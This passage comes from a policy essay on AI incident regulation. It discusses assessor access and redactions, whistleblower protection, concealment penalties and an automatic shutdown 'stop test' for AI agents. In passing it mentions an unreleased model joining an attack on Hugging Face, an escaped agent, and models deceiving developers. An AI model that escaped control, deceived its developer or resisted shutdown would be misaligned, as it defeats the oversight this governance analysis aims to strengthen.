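| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Limited to an agreed scope | A few models, selected evaluations and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in preset categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
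| Other terms | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because an unreleased model took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could not publish the result. It could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its findings unredacted, but that committee is not a regulator.

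Critics also doubt that the assessors will have enough access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule might well deter such an employee from mentioning an unreported incident. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

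Redactions have already limited what the public can learn from an assessor with wide access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. Byrne (2026) asked again on 4 December, this time in confidence, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

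These redactions concerned research methods, so they do not show that Anthropic would hide an incident. METR was also allowed to say publicly that it had left out evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Apollo and Transluce have some form of this right too. It makes a misleading report less likely, but it does not let outsiders check the conclusion. An incident law could solve much of the problem by letting assessors give regulators unredacted evidence in confidence, even when they cannot publish it.

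Payment is also a difficulty. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

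An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the case for pooled funding. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher, much as jurors had valued stolen cloth at just under five shillings. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, payment alone may not explain the result. Measuring pollution is also simpler than judging whether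 an AI model deceived its developer.

Developers currently give assessors access voluntarily. If an assessor's finding led automatically to a suspension, developers would have a strong reason to narrow that access or end it. A legislature that wanted to attach a fixed consequence to such findings would first have to make access compulsory.

#### Protected whistleblowers

Employees can see things that a visiting assessor cannot. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17 percent of them to light, compared with 10 percent for auditors. Employees revealed a much larger share in health care, where a whistleblower can receive part of the money the government recovers. Most of the whistleblowers the study could identify lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their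 duties changed.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, but it covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds test environments and notices an escaped agent might not be protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who could use the protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

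California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. But if an incident falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident, a company may break no law by failing to report it, and an employee who reveals it may not be protected. Widening the definition would protect more whistleblowers and produce more reports. Offering employees a reward might increase reporting further, but it could also encourage them to report weak suspicions or to wait until a small problem had grown enough to earn a larger reward.

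### Punishing concealment more than the incident

A law can keep a severe penalty and still encourage reporting if it reserves that penalty for companies that hide incidents. Suppose a developer that reports promptly faces a fixed seven-day suspension, while one that hides the incident faces 90 days and a $1 million fine. At the earlier rate of $200 million for 90 days, the short suspension costs about $15.6 million. Reporting is then the better choice if the developer thinks the regulator has at least an 8 percent chance of discovering the incident. When reporting and hiding both led to a 90-day suspension, that chance had to be at least 99.5 percent. Nobody has discretion over either penalty, so the rule remains predictable and hard to lobby against.

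Authorities sometimes impose large penalties for concealment. In 2015 General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over hiding its ignition switch defect, about 26 times the civil penalty it had paid for late reporting. After the scandal broke in 2014, carmakers recalled roughly 64 million vehicles in a year, about twice the previous record. Fear of ending up like GM probably contributed, but the recalls began before the $900 million settlement, and publicity, lawsuits and closer supervision increased at the same time.

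Concealment is hard to prove, and Valukas's inquiry at GM found no deliberate concealment. A very large fixed penalty for concealment could also recreate the problem of jury nullification, because a court that thought the penalty would ruin the company might prefer to find that the company had been confused. One remedy is to set a moderate penalty for any late report, whatever the reason, and a much heavier one where investigators can prove intent.

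Neither the late-reporting penalty nor the concealment penalty reaches a company that never looked for incidents, and heavier punishment for concealment gives companies more reason not to look. The late-reporting penalty would therefore have to apply from the date when a reasonable developer would have found the incident, and the regulator would have to require a minimum level of monitoring. Deciding what a reasonable developer would have found again requires judgement, but about the company's diligence rather than whether it deserves mercy.

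### When a fixed consequence is the better choice

A fixed consequence works best when outsiders measure the trigger, nobody can seriously dispute the measurement, and the harm could not be undone. When outsiders measure the trigger, the developer cannot avoid the consequence by failing to look or staying silent. A clear measurement leaves a reluctant official little room to find that the trigger was not met. An official's delay does more damage when the harm is irreversible, because compensation or a fine afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention.

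A stop test could meet these conditions. An inspector sends a shutdown command to an AI agent without warning, and the developer's systems must halt every copy within 60 seconds. If any copy is still running, the developer must keep that agent off the internet until it passes a second test. The inspector needs a clock and an independent record of the agent's activity, and does not have to decide what the agent intended. The consequence also ends as soon as the developer fixes the fault, so officials have less reason to think it unjust. By contrast, experts could argue for months over whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, although that harm is just as irreversible. The rule for closing failing banks had a similar weakness, because it depended on the banks' own accounts, which were open to dispute.

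A short pause can be justified on weaker evidence than a long suspension. Suppose an alarm might signal an incident that would cause $1 billion in irreversible harm, and that either one would prevent it. A 90-day suspension costing $200 million is worth imposing only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20 percent. At the same daily cost, a three-day pause costs about $6.7 million, which lowers the threshold to 0.7 percent. In the earlier example with safer models, fewer than 4 percent of alarms were real, which would justify the pause but not the suspension.

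A legislature could make a short pause automatic and leave any extension to officials who had seen the evidence. The pause would have to be long enough for them to examine it, and three days may be too few for a complicated incident. If officials extended nearly every pause to 90 days, developers would soon treat 90 days as the real penalty and have as much reason to hide an incident as before.
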